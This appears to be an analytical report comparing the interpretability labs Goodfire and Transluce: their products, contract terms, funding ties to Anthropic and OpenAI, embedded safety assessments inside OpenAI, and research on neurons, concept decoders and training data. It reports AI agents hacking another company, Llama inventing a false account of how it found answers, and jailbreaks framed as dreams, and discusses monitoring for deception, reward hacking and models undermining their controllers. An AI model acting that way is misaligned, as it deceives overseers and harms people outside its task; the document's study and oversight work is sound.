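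Balsam said the subscription isn't making significant money at this price. He hopes to lower the price as the agents use fewer tokens for the same work.

Goodfire is therefore selling to the kind of buyer that companies neglect, according to the public-goods argument. In the hypothetical $5 million tool example, each small user could pay $30,000. Silico costs $12,000 a year, so a university group could afford a seat or two. But the group would be renting the tool and couldn't change it, and Goodfire could raise the price or replace Silico as it replaced Ember.

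### Who owns the results

Balsam says that a general coding agent can't match Silico partly because Goodfire's researchers wrote all its prompts and instructions by hand. That know-how is easy to copy, so Goodfire's *Silico Terms of Use* forbid customers to reverse-engineer the software, make their own version or pass it on. Goodfire also has a more general contract, Goodfire's *Master Services Agreement*, for its hosted software and services. The two contracts treat customers' data differently:

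| | Silico terms | General services contract |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's models and data | Customer owns them | Customer owns them |
| Customer's prompts and results | Customer owns them, but Goodfire may use them permanently to train, improve and sell Silico | Customer owns them, and Goodfire may not use them to train general models |
| Goodfire's software and methods | Goodfire owns them | Goodfire owns them |

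Under the Silico terms, Goodfire may not use prompts and results in a way that identifies the customer or reveals its confidential information, but it could still learn a great deal from them. If a hundred customers try to fix the same kind of training failure, Goodfire can see which experiments tend to work and build that into the agent. When an academic group publishes a paper, everyone can learn from it, but the many failed experiments behind the paper would help only Goodfire. Customers with enough bargaining power can negotiate different terms, because an individual order form overrides the standard ones.

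Ownership is less clear for a probe that Silico trains on a customer's model. Under the terms, Goodfire owns any probes it provides as part of the platform, while the customer owns the "outputs" of its own work. A customer planning to run such a probe for years would want to settle ownership first, since it has to delete Goodfire's property when the contract ends.

Neither contract forbids customers to publish what they find. But each side must keep the other's confidential information secret for five years, and trade secrets for longer, so Goodfire can't freely publish what it learns about a client's model.

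How much Goodfire publishes about its work varies widely from client to client. Its work with the Arc Institute on the DNA model Evo 2 appeared in *Nature*. It also published an article about using probes to detect personal information in a working product for Rakuten. *Understand and debug your AI model* describes a job for a robotics team in only a few lines. Goodfire traced the robot's unstable behavior to "brittle internal features," but gives no numbers and doesn't name the team, so other robotics researchers can't learn much from the description.

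Goodfire announced its work with Mayo Clinic in September 2025. They planned to study models trained on DNA, partly in the hope of finding new signs of disease and partly to check whether the models' predictions are based on sound biology. The work follows Mayo's rules on patient data, which would limit what either organization could publish. Goodfire also disclosed that Mayo has a financial interest in the technology, but not how large it is. Mayo, a nonprofit, will spend any proceeds on patient care, education and research, but it still stands to gain if the technology sells. Any praise from Mayo should therefore carry less weight than praise from a hospital with no financial interest.

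### Docent and Monitor

Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) is a good example of what Docent can do with the records of AI agents. Terminal-Bench tests how well models carry out complicated tasks by typing commands into a computer. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex had unexpectedly scored 6.5 percentage points below the older GPT-5 Codex.

Transluce ran the benchmark again and found a gap of 11.4 points. It then used Docent to compare one model's failures with the other's successes on the same tasks, and found a likely cause in under an hour. GPT-5.1 Codex ran out of time in 49% of its attempts, often during slow jobs such as training a model or cracking a password, compared with 29% for the older model. The instructions never mentioned a time limit. On tasks where neither model ran out of time, the newer one was ahead by 7 points.

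The last figure overstates GPT-5.1 Codex's performance, because leaving out the tasks on which it was too slow removes many of its failures. But the time limit convincingly explains much of the gap, and readers couldn't have guessed this from the leaderboard. Transluce invites readers to replicate the analysis, though they are unlikely to get identical numbers, since Transluce's own rerun produced a gap nearly twice as large as the official one.

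Transluce told donors that more than 25 organizations used Docent, including the safety groups METR, Redwood Research and Palisade, researchers at Princeton, government evaluators and the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates. The AI developer Anthropic used Docent in its safety analysis of Claude 4 before releasing the model.

Docent is the only tool in Transluce's product menu, and some of the lab's earned revenue presumably came from organizations paying for Docent or for help with it. The lab's independence policy allows it to sell products to AI developers too.

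Transluce released Monitor, the tool in the "berry" example, in October 2024 as an interface for exploring what happens inside Llama. Monitor appears near the bottom of Transluce's research list and has been less prominent than Docent, which has documentation, a record of updates, its own blog and a discussion group for users.

### Why they give some things away

In a simple account of the incentives, a company would publish enough to attract staff and customers and keep private whatever its rivals could copy. A nonprofit would publish because donors pay it to, but would gain little from maintaining old code, since few donors are interested in bug fixes.

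Goodfire keeps Silico's instructions private but publishes papers that make its researchers better known. The reward-hacking paper has 18 authors, any of whom would probably find a company less attractive if it forbade publication. Transluce can cite a new report in its next appeal to donors, but an update to Monitor would hardly be worth mentioning.

Goodfire gave away the Llama autoencoders at the core of Ember, though a rival could copy them in an afternoon, while Transluce looks after Docent carefully. The account doesn't explain these choices, which may depend on how widely each tool can be used. An autoencoder works with only one model, and customers move to newer models within a year or two, so Goodfire lost little by giving its autoencoders away and gained some publicity. The Qwen atlas and Transluce's neuron descriptions are also tied to one model, and both are free. Silico works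 on a customer's own model and Docent works on almost any agent's records, so people have a reason to keep paying for them.

If this explanation is right, having regular users affects which tools an organization maintains more than being a nonprofit does. Goodfire, which is venture-backed, moved on from Ember much as Transluce, a nonprofit, moved on from Monitor.

Legal form matters more for work that nobody would buy. In July 2026 Transluce published WeirdChat, a collection of questions that language models reliably answer strangely. In one, a group needs a driver, and one person has had four drinks while everyone else has had eight. Models consistently answer that the person with four drinks should drive. A Goodfire researcher traced the mistake to a single neuron that became more active as the number of drinks went up, but not active enough. Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that increasing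 the neuron's activity corrected the answer without side effects.

Goodfire used Transluce's collection to produce a striking example of its own methods, and Transluce received no revenue. As a charity, Transluce can be happy with that result, since it wanted people to use the collection. But it also has to persuade donors to pay for the next one, and they may not hear how Goodfire used this one.

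Companies can also share for reasons that have little to do with profit. Balsam wants more people to be able to train and study models, so that a few large developers don't control the technology. He also doesn't expect Silico to ruin Goodfire's seven-figure contracts, because he thinks that a better tool makes skilled operators more valuable and that Goodfire has the most skilled operators. If he is wrong, Goodfire will have a commercial reason to put less of its know-how into the product.

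### Withholding for safety

Both organizations could also do harm by publishing too much, because a feature that makes a model refuse dangerous requests can be turned down as well as up. Goodfire removed harmful features from Ember and also filtered what users typed and what the model answered.

The filters work only on Goodfire's own servers, so once the company released the autoencoders, anyone could run them without a filter. Removing harmful features from the files would have helped a little, but a determined user could train another autoencoder on Llama and find those features again. Goodfire's policy was therefore better suited to a hosted service than to an open release. The risk was probably small, because people who want a harmful answer from an open-weight model have easier ways to get one.

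Balsam makes a similar distinction for Silico. He thinks removing refusals from an eight-billion-parameter model harms nobody, but doing the same to an agent with trillions of parameters and access to many chips is far more dangerous. Silico uses a language model and internal-activity monitors to catch misuse. He said the hard part was deciding when to step in without hindering legitimate science.

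Transluce faces a similar decision about releasing the small models it trained to get past the safeguards of frontier systems. Developers can learn of a weakness from a report, whereas releasing the models would let anyone exploit it. Keeping such models private is sensible, but other researchers then have to take more of the result on trust. Goodfire partly dealt with this problem for Ember by letting safety researchers apply to see the removed features, but it chose who got access.

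## How far each kind of lab depends on frontier developers

Goodfire and Transluce both rely on frontier developers for money and for access to models that outsiders can't download, and the money is easier to trace than the access.

### Shares and gifts

Anthropic has had an interest in Goodfire's success almost from the start. Menlo Ventures invested in Goodfire's seed round through the Anthology Fund, which it runs with Anthropic. Goodfire was the first company from that fund to "graduate" to a full Series A, and Anthropic invested directly in that round. Menlo's announcement doesn't give the size of Anthropic's stake. The board seat it mentions went to a Menlo partner, not to Anthropic, although Menlo presumably wants to stay on good terms with its fund partner.

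Transluce reports its own ties more exactly. In 2025, 32% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted gifts. It received nothing directly from the developers themselves. These figures count only people who worked at a developer when they gave, so the 32% would exclude a gift from someone who had left Anthropic a month earlier with a large holding of its shares.

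Anthropic's shares in Goodfire carry more formal power than a gift does. Shareholders usually vote on a sale of the company, and those with large enough stakes can sue over its public purpose. A donor who makes an unrestricted gift to Transluce has no vote and can't choose which project the money pays for.

Donors can stop giving, whereas Goodfire can keep Anthropic's money even after publishing something Anthropic dislikes. If Transluce raised $11 million, its recent target, and Anthropic employees gave 32% of that, losing their donations would cost it about $3.5 million, enough to pay 14 researchers at the bottom of its advertised salary range. How likely this is depends on how many donors there are, which Transluce doesn't disclose. The risk would be greater if one employee gave the whole 32%, and could change their mind over one report, than if thirty employees each gave about 1%, since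 they would be unlikely to all stop at once.

The two kinds of backer also want different things. Anthropic makes money if Goodfire prospers, even if the profits come from work for OpenAI. Transluce's donors get no financial return, and some may give because they want someone to check their employer's work. Their wealth probably still depends on their employer's share price, but a critical report from a 20-person lab is unlikely to move that price much.

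Even if none of this affects the research, it can make readers doubt the findings. Suppose Transluce published a comparison in which Anthropic's models looked more honest than OpenAI's. Readers could reasonably point out that Anthropic employees had given the lab about five times as much as OpenAI employees had. Goodfire would face a similar suspicion if it published something unflattering about an OpenAI model, because one of its shareholders competes with OpenAI.

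### Two labs inside OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic said it would let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company, had recently alarmed the public. Ten days after Altman's promise, OpenAI published four areas it wanted outsiders to assess and seven principles for doing so. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one principle gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

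On November 16, OpenAI named Transluce, Goodfire, Apollo Research and METR as its first embedded assessors. The group includes both a nonprofit interpretability lab, Transluce, and a venture-backed one, Goodfire, which allows a comparison of how OpenAI treats each.

Transluce has published the terms of its pilot, but less is public about Goodfire's. For Goodfire, the table relies on OpenAI's short description of the assignment, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and on NPR's account of the rules for all four assessors. "Not stated" means that neither source covers the point.

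| | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Judge how well OpenAI's internal tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Monitor and debug training runs, and work on alignment |
| Length | Six weeks from early December | Not stated |
| Access | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; their raw written reasoning; selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents | Model internals, studied with Goodfire's own platform; extent not stated |
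| Payment | None, but OpenAI covers compute, equipment and workspace | Not stated |
| Main audience | OpenAI and the public | OpenAI's own researchers |
| Right to publish | Its own report, but no results on internal-only models | Will publish "learnings and findings"; terms not stated |
| Redaction | OpenAI sees the report first and can request removal of non-public information | OpenAI redacts confidential information |
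| Disclosure of limits | Will report which requests OpenAI declined and how that affected the conclusions | Not stated |

For interpretability, the most important difference is in access. Goodfire, the company, will study what happens inside OpenAI's models. Transluce, the nonprofit, is checking OpenAI's tests. Its terms cover the models' written reasoning and let it use some of its own tools, but don't mention internal activity. Transluce can ask for more access as the pilot goes on, and OpenAI will decide. This division of work may reflect what each lab does best, since Transluce's most widely used tool reads transcripts.

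The two labs' work also has different audiences. OpenAI's researchers are to use Goodfire's findings to make safety improvements, which led Mowshowitz to write that the arrangement "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI." He was still glad that OpenAI was getting more help with interpretability. His description seems fair even if OpenAI isn't paying, because OpenAI is the main audience for the findings. Such work could make OpenAI's models safer without the public learning much about how safe they are.

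It also tests two things that Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, said earlier in 2026. He called frontier developers terrible customers, partly because they would soon learn to do without their supplier, and an assignment inside OpenAI gives OpenAI's researchers a good opportunity to learn. He also advised against using Goodfire's training techniques in frontier training runs for now. OpenAI's description would allow watching a run with probes, which is consistent with that advice, or changing the training whenever a probe finds something, which might not be.

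### What Transluce can and can't report

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but within limits that could matter a great deal. If OpenAI's test for deception worked on a publicly available model but missed obvious deception in a newer, internal-only one, Transluce could publish the first result but would have to leave out the second. OpenAI has a commercial reason to keep unreleased models secret, but an internal model can do harm before its release, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

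The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to this committee, after raising them with its contact at OpenAI and the company's executives. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but Transluce's own independence policy gives the OpenAI Foundation as an example of an organization that counts as a developer because its governance is so closely tied to one. The committee may well overrule OpenAI's management, but it isn't an outside body.

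OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who take part. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which is normal for anyone who handles a company's secrets. The terms don't mention screening for opinions, though an outsider would find it hard to tell if OpenAI had rejected someone for theirs.

The timing also gives OpenAI some leverage. The pilot should end in mid-January 2027, and both sides intend to follow it early that year with a fuller assessment, though they haven't settled the details. Transluce could therefore be writing its conclusions about OpenAI while asking it for broader access. Even without any threat, a lab that wants to be invited back might describe a serious gap in the tests as an area for improvement.

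Transluce has a good defense against pressure because it can describe the pressure in public. If OpenAI declines a request, Transluce will say so in the report and explain what difference it made. If the request was for a particular set of transcripts, readers can draw a conclusion from the refusal even without knowing what the transcripts contained. Goodfire's assignment may include a similar right, but OpenAI doesn't mention one in its description.

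### The argument over "employee-like" access

Critics objected mainly that OpenAI had promised more. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of them could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx thinks talking to staff is important because it can "help you find your blind spots." An assessor who sees only the documents it asked for may never learn about an experiment that worries employees.

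Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI fired in October, thought embedded auditing would serve its purpose only if auditors had real employee-level access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job." He said Altman had overpromised and the company wanted to quietly walk the promise back. Korbak has reason to be angry with OpenAI, but he knows the subject well because he was the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

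OpenAI's Lama Ahmad replied that the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. A spokesperson told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to employees who weren't on the approved list, that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time, and that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations. Formal standards may have been lacking, but in September Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had suggested that assessors should set out to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. It had also warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little without enough access, resources and influence on decisions.

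Transluce doesn't claim to have what Altman promised. In its announcement, it calls the pilot a first step and says the access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the program as a whole because nobody had forced OpenAI to do it and the assessors were credible, but he thought it plainly fell short of the September pledge. He found it plausible that the program met OpenAI's separate commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government.

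OpenAI gives METR more freedom within a narrow subject. METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and it can set its own priorities and repeat its searches and experiments as it sees fit. Transluce can also request whatever it wants, but its task is to review OpenAI's existing tests.

### Apollo as a mixed case

Apollo Research, a former nonprofit that is now a public benefit corporation, resembles both Transluce and Goodfire in some ways. It still receives philanthropic support, but it also offers a monitoring product called Watcher. It will work inside OpenAI to investigate whether models try to undermine the people or systems that control them, and whether OpenAI would notice.

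This gives Apollo conflicting incentives. It may want OpenAI's future business, which is a reason to be gentle, but it also has a monitoring product, so it has something to gain from finding that existing monitoring is inadequate. Accounting firms that sell consulting to the companies they audit have a similar problem. Transluce has it to some extent too, because a critical report on OpenAI's tests could make Docent look more useful.

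Apollo nevertheless negotiated strong rights to publish. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months, and Apollo considers the right to explain the limits of its work essential. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot redact information merely because a finding is unfavorable.

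Apollo can't publish something an OpenAI employee said in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned over lunch that a test had stopped working in October, Apollo would have to find the failure in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited the conclusions.

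Apollo has already used its freedom to complain about OpenAI. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (December 4, 2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot so much that Apollo might not be able to reach a conclusion. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training." OpenAI said the pilot gave Apollo access to models, training records, monitoring information, staff support and computing resources. The two accounts could both be accurate, since OpenAI could have provided all of these for just one part of a model's training.

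The episode is some evidence that legal form matters less than the terms of access. A for-profit company with a product to promote publicly criticized a powerful developer while its own staff were still working there. A nonprofit might have found this easier but would have needed the same contractual right to speak. Apollo may also have had more to lose by staying quiet, because much of what it offers is its reputation as an evaluator.

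### OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire

OpenAI explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion while OpenAI's staff were scrambling to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside OpenAI, according to The Information.

According to Mowshowitz's account of the report, Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable another way. That could mean more useful to the world or worth more money. OpenAI was considering a price at least four times the valuation at which investors had bought shares in February, and investors who pass up such a large gain after a few months may expect a larger one later. Or Goodfire's directors may have decided that the company could do more good by working with many organizations.

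In a sale, Anthropic would have received at least $50 million from its main rival for every 1% of Goodfire it owned, assuming all shares sold for the same price. The rival would have gained control of an interpretability company that Anthropic had helped to fund.

Other developers would have had more to worry about. Suppose Google had given Goodfire access to an unreleased model to find out why its training was unstable, and OpenAI had then bought Goodfire. OpenAI would normally take on Goodfire's duty to keep its clients' information secret, but the researchers who had spent months studying the Google model would now work for OpenAI, and they couldn't forget which experiments had failed. Google would probably end the contract and have to replace Goodfire's tools.

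The possibility of a sale can hurt Goodfire even if no sale takes place. A developer that thinks a competitor might own Goodfire in two years has good reason to share as little as possible with Goodfire. Independence is therefore commercially useful to Goodfire, at least while it hopes to work for several developers. Smaller customers, such as hospitals, have less to fear because they don't compete with OpenAI, although they might still worry about what happens to the product they use.

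Transluce has no shares, so a developer can't gain control of it by buying them. A developer could still hire its best people, or become so important for access that the lab avoids offending it. Goodfire faces both of these dangers and could also be sold.

### Rules meant to protect independence

Transluce's independence policy requires staff to report possible conflicts of interest before evaluating a system for the public. At a minimum, nobody who works for a developer or has a significant financial interest in it, including through a spouse or dependent, may evaluate its models. A researcher who joined from OpenAI and kept a large block of its shares would have to stay out of the OpenAI pilot. The policy doesn't define "significant," so Transluce has to use its judgment about smaller holdings.

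The policy can't remove a conflict that affects the whole lab. Donations from Anthropic employees help pay all salaries, including those of researchers who own no shares. Transluce handles this by disclosing, when it publishes findings about a model, whether it has received money from the developer, the developer's immediate competitors or employees of any of these companies. Its report on OpenAI should therefore mention the donations from both Anthropic and OpenAI employees.

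The policy bans funding that comes with editorial conditions, but it defines funding as donations and revenue, which leaves out free computing. OpenAI can therefore pay for the pilot's compute and forbid Transluce to publish results on internal-only models without breaking the rule. Transluce has disclosed both arrangements.

The standard behind the policy is the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Requirement 2.3 obliges evaluators to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. Transluce will also use AEF-1 to describe the conditions it worked under at OpenAI. If the other assessors did the same, readers could compare the four pilots point by point, which they currently can't.

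FAR AI, the nonprofit whose study of training against probes complicated Goodfire's results, caps its income from for-profit AI developers and charities acting on their behalf at 10% of its annual revenue, according to its *We are committed to transparency*. For a lab with $11 million in annual revenue, the same limit would be $1.1 million, about the size of one of Goodfire's smaller contracts.

FAR AI's cap applies to money from developers, but the policy does not mention personal gifts from their employees. Transluce would have met the cap in 2025 because it received no money from developers as organizations, even though developers' employees provided 38% of its revenue. Transluce itself has no cap and could in principle earn most of its revenue from OpenAI, as long as it disclosed this. A policy that combined FAR AI's limit with Transluce's disclosure of employee gifts would be stronger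 than either.

The two nonprofits also disagree about whether to charge developers. FAR AI charges them market rates where practical, because it doesn't want charitable money to subsidize private companies. Transluce accepts no payment for the OpenAI pilot. This gives it one less reason to please OpenAI, but donors are then paying its staff to review the tests of a company that could afford to pay them. The donors may think this worthwhile if the public learns enough from the report, but the more OpenAI redacts, the closer the pilot comes to free consulting.

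FAR AI has turned down contracts that would restrict its right to publish. It won't withhold a finding to protect a company from competitors, though it may wait for a developer to fix a dangerous flaw. But it may sign confidentiality agreements and give its client ownership of the results, so it often can't discuss its tests of unreleased models. It promises never to give up its freedom to comment on publicly available models. In practice, these terms are close to what Transluce agreed to at OpenAI.

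Goodfire doesn't appear to have published a comparable policy. During the assessment it is subject to OpenAI's conflict rules, so the developer writes the rules for its own assessor. The cooling-off periods in those rules would do little to address Goodfire's larger conflict unless they also covered a purchase of the company.

Goodfire could easily improve matters by disclosing how much of the company Anthropic owns and what share of its revenue comes from each frontier developer. Promising to disclose acquisition talks would be harder, because companies usually keep those secret and Goodfire's directors may have to consider a serious offer. Readers of a Goodfire report on OpenAI would therefore have to trust that the two companies weren't negotiating a sale while Goodfire wrote it.

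### Working without a developer's permission

Neither lab needs a frontier developer's permission for most of its published work. Goodfire, for example, used Ai2's fully open models and data to trace unwanted behavior to training examples, so no frontier developer had to approve its staff or conclusions. Other researchers can also check that work, whereas nobody outside OpenAI will be able to reproduce what Goodfire finds there.

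Open-weight models still come from companies with their own interests. Much of Goodfire's and Transluce's early work used Llama, and Meta is one of the developers named in Transluce's policy. But Meta can't take back copies already downloaded or require researchers to show it a paper before publication. It can only decline to release the next model, which would leave researchers studying an old one.

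Transluce says that embedded assessments can't replace other forms of public oversight, and that it will continue its fully public research and its investigations of incidents. It is free to publish what it likes from those investigations, but it can lack evidence that developers hold. For example, Transluce couldn't tell whose model was behind the newspaper searches, though it might have found out quickly from the developer's records.

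## Whether open nonprofit tools keep pace

A small lab could keep pace with a richer one by inventing methods that are as good, studying models that are as large, getting as many people to use its tools, or having as much influence on how developers build their models. Transluce does much better by some of these measures than others, and its most popular tool isn't the work that competes most directly with Goodfire's.

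### Finding circuits in neurons

Transluce's most rigorous work on model internals concerns circuits, which are sets of components inside a model that are enough to produce one behavior. Most researchers had looked for circuits among sparse autoencoder features because they thought neurons were too tangled to use. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that neurons work about as well.

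They tested grammar in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars," the model should continue with "have" and not "has," and the researchers wanted to find the neurons responsible. They compared each sentence x with a version x′ that had a singular subject, and scored every neuron v:

score(v) = (v(x) − v(x′)) × ∂m/∂v

Here m is how strongly the model favors the right verb over the wrong one, and ∂m/∂v is how much m changes when the neuron's activity changes slightly. A neuron scores high if its activity differs between the two sentences and the answer depends on that activity. Their method estimates these scores with one backward pass through the model instead of the usual ten, because it replaces the nonlinear parts of the calculation with linear approximations.

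To check a circuit, they left its neurons alone and set all the others to their average activity:

faithfulness = (m for the circuit − m with every neuron averaged) ÷ (m for the whole model − m with every neuron averaged)

A circuit of about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons scored close to 1 on sentences the researchers had held back, meaning it reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. Circuits made of autoencoder features were no smaller.

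Part of the earlier case against neurons apparently came from an unfair comparison. Researchers had compared autoencoder features with a whole layer's output, which mixes the contributions of thousands of neurons. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activity before this mixing, the circuits shrank about a hundredfold.

The researchers then repeated a case study that Anthropic had done on one of its own models with a more expensive tool. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. The method found 257 neurons that mattered in Llama. The researchers picked out 23 with especially clear descriptions, and these fell into the same six groups that Anthropic had found. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, Llama named the capital of a different state. Changing the "state" group, however, never altered the top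 answer. Across 50 such questions, adjusting one neuron usually made Llama answer with the state instead of its capital.

This is a good result for a lab without much money, because the method needs no autoencoder and the code is public. But Arora and colleagues admit that 257 neurons for one simple question is still more than a person can easily follow, and choosing 23 of them by hand makes it possible to pick the ones that fit a preferred explanation.

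### The dispute over Cammarata's essay

Goodfire published its own case for neurons a year later, in the paper by Tigges and colleagues. They say they are continuing a line of work that includes "Arora & Wu, 2025," which is apparently the Transluce paper, cited by the year it first appeared.

Agents also wrote descriptions of neurons in a newer model, and the team tested the descriptions in several ways, including two that a description would fail if it merely sounded right. In the range where a neuron fires strongly, a simulation based only on its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. A model could also use a description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

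The paper accompanies Nick Cammarata's essay, which makes a much bolder claim about neural networks in general. Cammarata starts with a mistake he thinks he made. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a car feature in an image model that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the feature there for later neurons to retrieve. He now says that no later neuron retrieves it, and he knows of no other published example.

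He thinks a neuron that seems to detect several unrelated things usually started by detecting one and expanded from there. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself," which doesn't contain "iy." He also trained improved versions of the image model across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars instead of one for each kind. The usual theory predicts instead that they would combine unrelated things in one neuron.

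In preliminary audits of the open-weight language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

These percentages depend heavily on what counts as one job. One neuron fires strongly for the *Titanic* and weakly for other voyages and for steam engines. A researcher would count one job if they ignored the weak activity, but might count three if they included it. Cammarata acknowledges this and adds that early readers felt lost without a rough number.

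According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's coverage, one researcher called the essay a major moment in scientific history and another called it the most important AI paper of the year. Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Potts had given feedback on a draft of Transluce's circuits paper, so he already knew some of the evidence for studying neurons directly.

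Cammarata's numbers and Jacob Hilton's estimate that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models could both be about right. A researcher can know what makes each neuron fire without knowing how thousands of them work together to produce an answer. Transluce's paper partly supports both men. Neurons were usable building blocks, as Cammarata believes, but even a question about Dallas involved more of them than a person can follow.

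Transluce published the narrower claim first, with a method other labs could run, but Goodfire's bolder version got most of the attention. This is evidence that Transluce does good research but has trouble getting it noticed.

### Putting internal activity into words

Another way to understand a model is to train a second model to answer questions about it. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) built such a system for Llama 3.1 8B in *Predictive Concept Decoders*. Its encoder takes in Llama's internal activity and picks 16 active concepts for each token from a list of 32,768. Its decoder, a copy of Llama with some extra trained parameters, receives only those concepts and a question, such as whether Llama is using a shortcut. The encoder never receives the question, so it has to pick concepts that would help answer many different questions.

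The encoder and decoder both learned from ordinary web text. The researchers took the activity from 16 tokens in the middle of a passage, passed it through the encoder, and had the decoder predict the next 16 tokens. This stage required no labels. They then trained the decoder on questions about what Llama had assumed about a user, such as the user's job.

In one test, the team tricked Llama into giving dangerous instructions and asked the decoder what Llama was thinking about. When the team presented the request as part of a dream, the decoder recognized the harmful request 50% of the time. Every other method, including asking Llama itself, succeeded less than 30% of the time. On a more complicated trick, removing the 16-concept limit more than tripled the decoder's success rate.

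The team also asked Llama for large prime numbers while giving it each answer as a "top-secret shortcut." When they asked afterward whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to make up a clever mathematical trick. The decoder was much more likely to reveal the hint, though here too it did best without the limit.

The limit lets people check the decoder's answers against a short list of concepts. When Llama refused dangerous requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts concerned legal or formal matters and responsibility. This supports the decoder's answers less than it seems to, because a request for bomb-making instructions could activate legal concepts whatever the real reason for refusing. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't test the reason directly.

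The results also complicate Transluce's argument that understanding grows with compute. The decoder kept improving on several tasks up to 72 million tokens of training text, but the concepts stopped getting much clearer after about 100 million. Ordinary autoencoders with 50 active features started out behind the new system and overtook it sometime after 36 million tokens. The researchers suspect that their training task is too easy for the encoder to keep learning from it. If so, ten times the compute wouldn't have helped much without a better task.

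Less than five months after the Transluce paper, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published a system that describes a model's internal activity in words, which they had used on Claude Opus 4.6 before that model's release. The system learns by reconstructing the original activity rather than by predicting what comes next. AI agents using it did better than other methods at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, sometimes without seeing the data that had made it misaligned.

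Both labs built on earlier work, which in Transluce's case included LatentQA, a 2024 method for asking questions about a model's internal activity. But the order of events fits Neel Nanda's praise of Transluce for being early. Transluce published a promising version on a small open-weight model, and Anthropic soon had a related tool working on a product with many users. Anthropic then released its training code and trained versions of the tool for popular open models, so Transluce could use them too.

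### Tracing behavior to training data

Goodfire's work with Ai2 starts from the training data instead of the finished model. In preference training, a model sees pairs of answers to the same prompt and learns to favor the one marked as better. Ai2 trained its open model Olmo 3 this way on hundreds of thousands of examples. The training improved Olmo's general abilities but made it more willing to comply with harmful requests, for instance when they were presented as part of a story.

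Goodfire used predictive data debugging, its method for forecasting what a model will learn from a dataset, to trace part of the problem to particular pairs of answers. The answer marked as better in these pairs complied with a harmful request, while the other discouraged it. The researchers then tried changing the data to fix the problem without losing the other improvements.

The method also found a cluster of fan-fiction prompts about characters who relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. Training had made Olmo more willing to write these stories. The example is silly, but it shows that the method can find problems nobody would have thought to include in a safety test.

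Ai2's account gives no figures for how much more often Olmo complied with harmful requests or how much of the increase the fixes removed, so the work is better evidence that the method can find causes than that it can correct them.

Goodfire depended on a nonprofit here. Ai2 publishes its data, its training recipe, and copies of the model from different stages of training, so Goodfire could change one part of the process and compare the result with the official model. It couldn't have done this with an open-weight model whose data was unpublished.

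In November 2026, Transluce published *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* and *Scaling Laws for Finetuning Effect Prediction*, which address closely related questions. A scaling law describes how performance changes with the amount of data or compute, and finetuning is further training of a finished model. Within about two months of each other, both labs had published work on predicting, before training, how a dataset will affect a model.

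Transluce has no counterpart to Goodfire's Alzheimer's finding because it doesn't work on models for biology. The finding is also harder to assess than the other results, because a biomarker has to work in patients the researchers haven't studied, and the announcement of a funding round provides little evidence of that.

Transluce has kept up on methods better than one would expect given its smaller budget. It worked on neuron circuits before Goodfire did, and it developed its concept decoders before Anthropic published a counterpart. The larger teams have been better at developing such ideas further.

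### The size of the models

| Work | Published | Model studied | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues (Transluce) | November 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B | About 200 neurons are enough for verb agreement |
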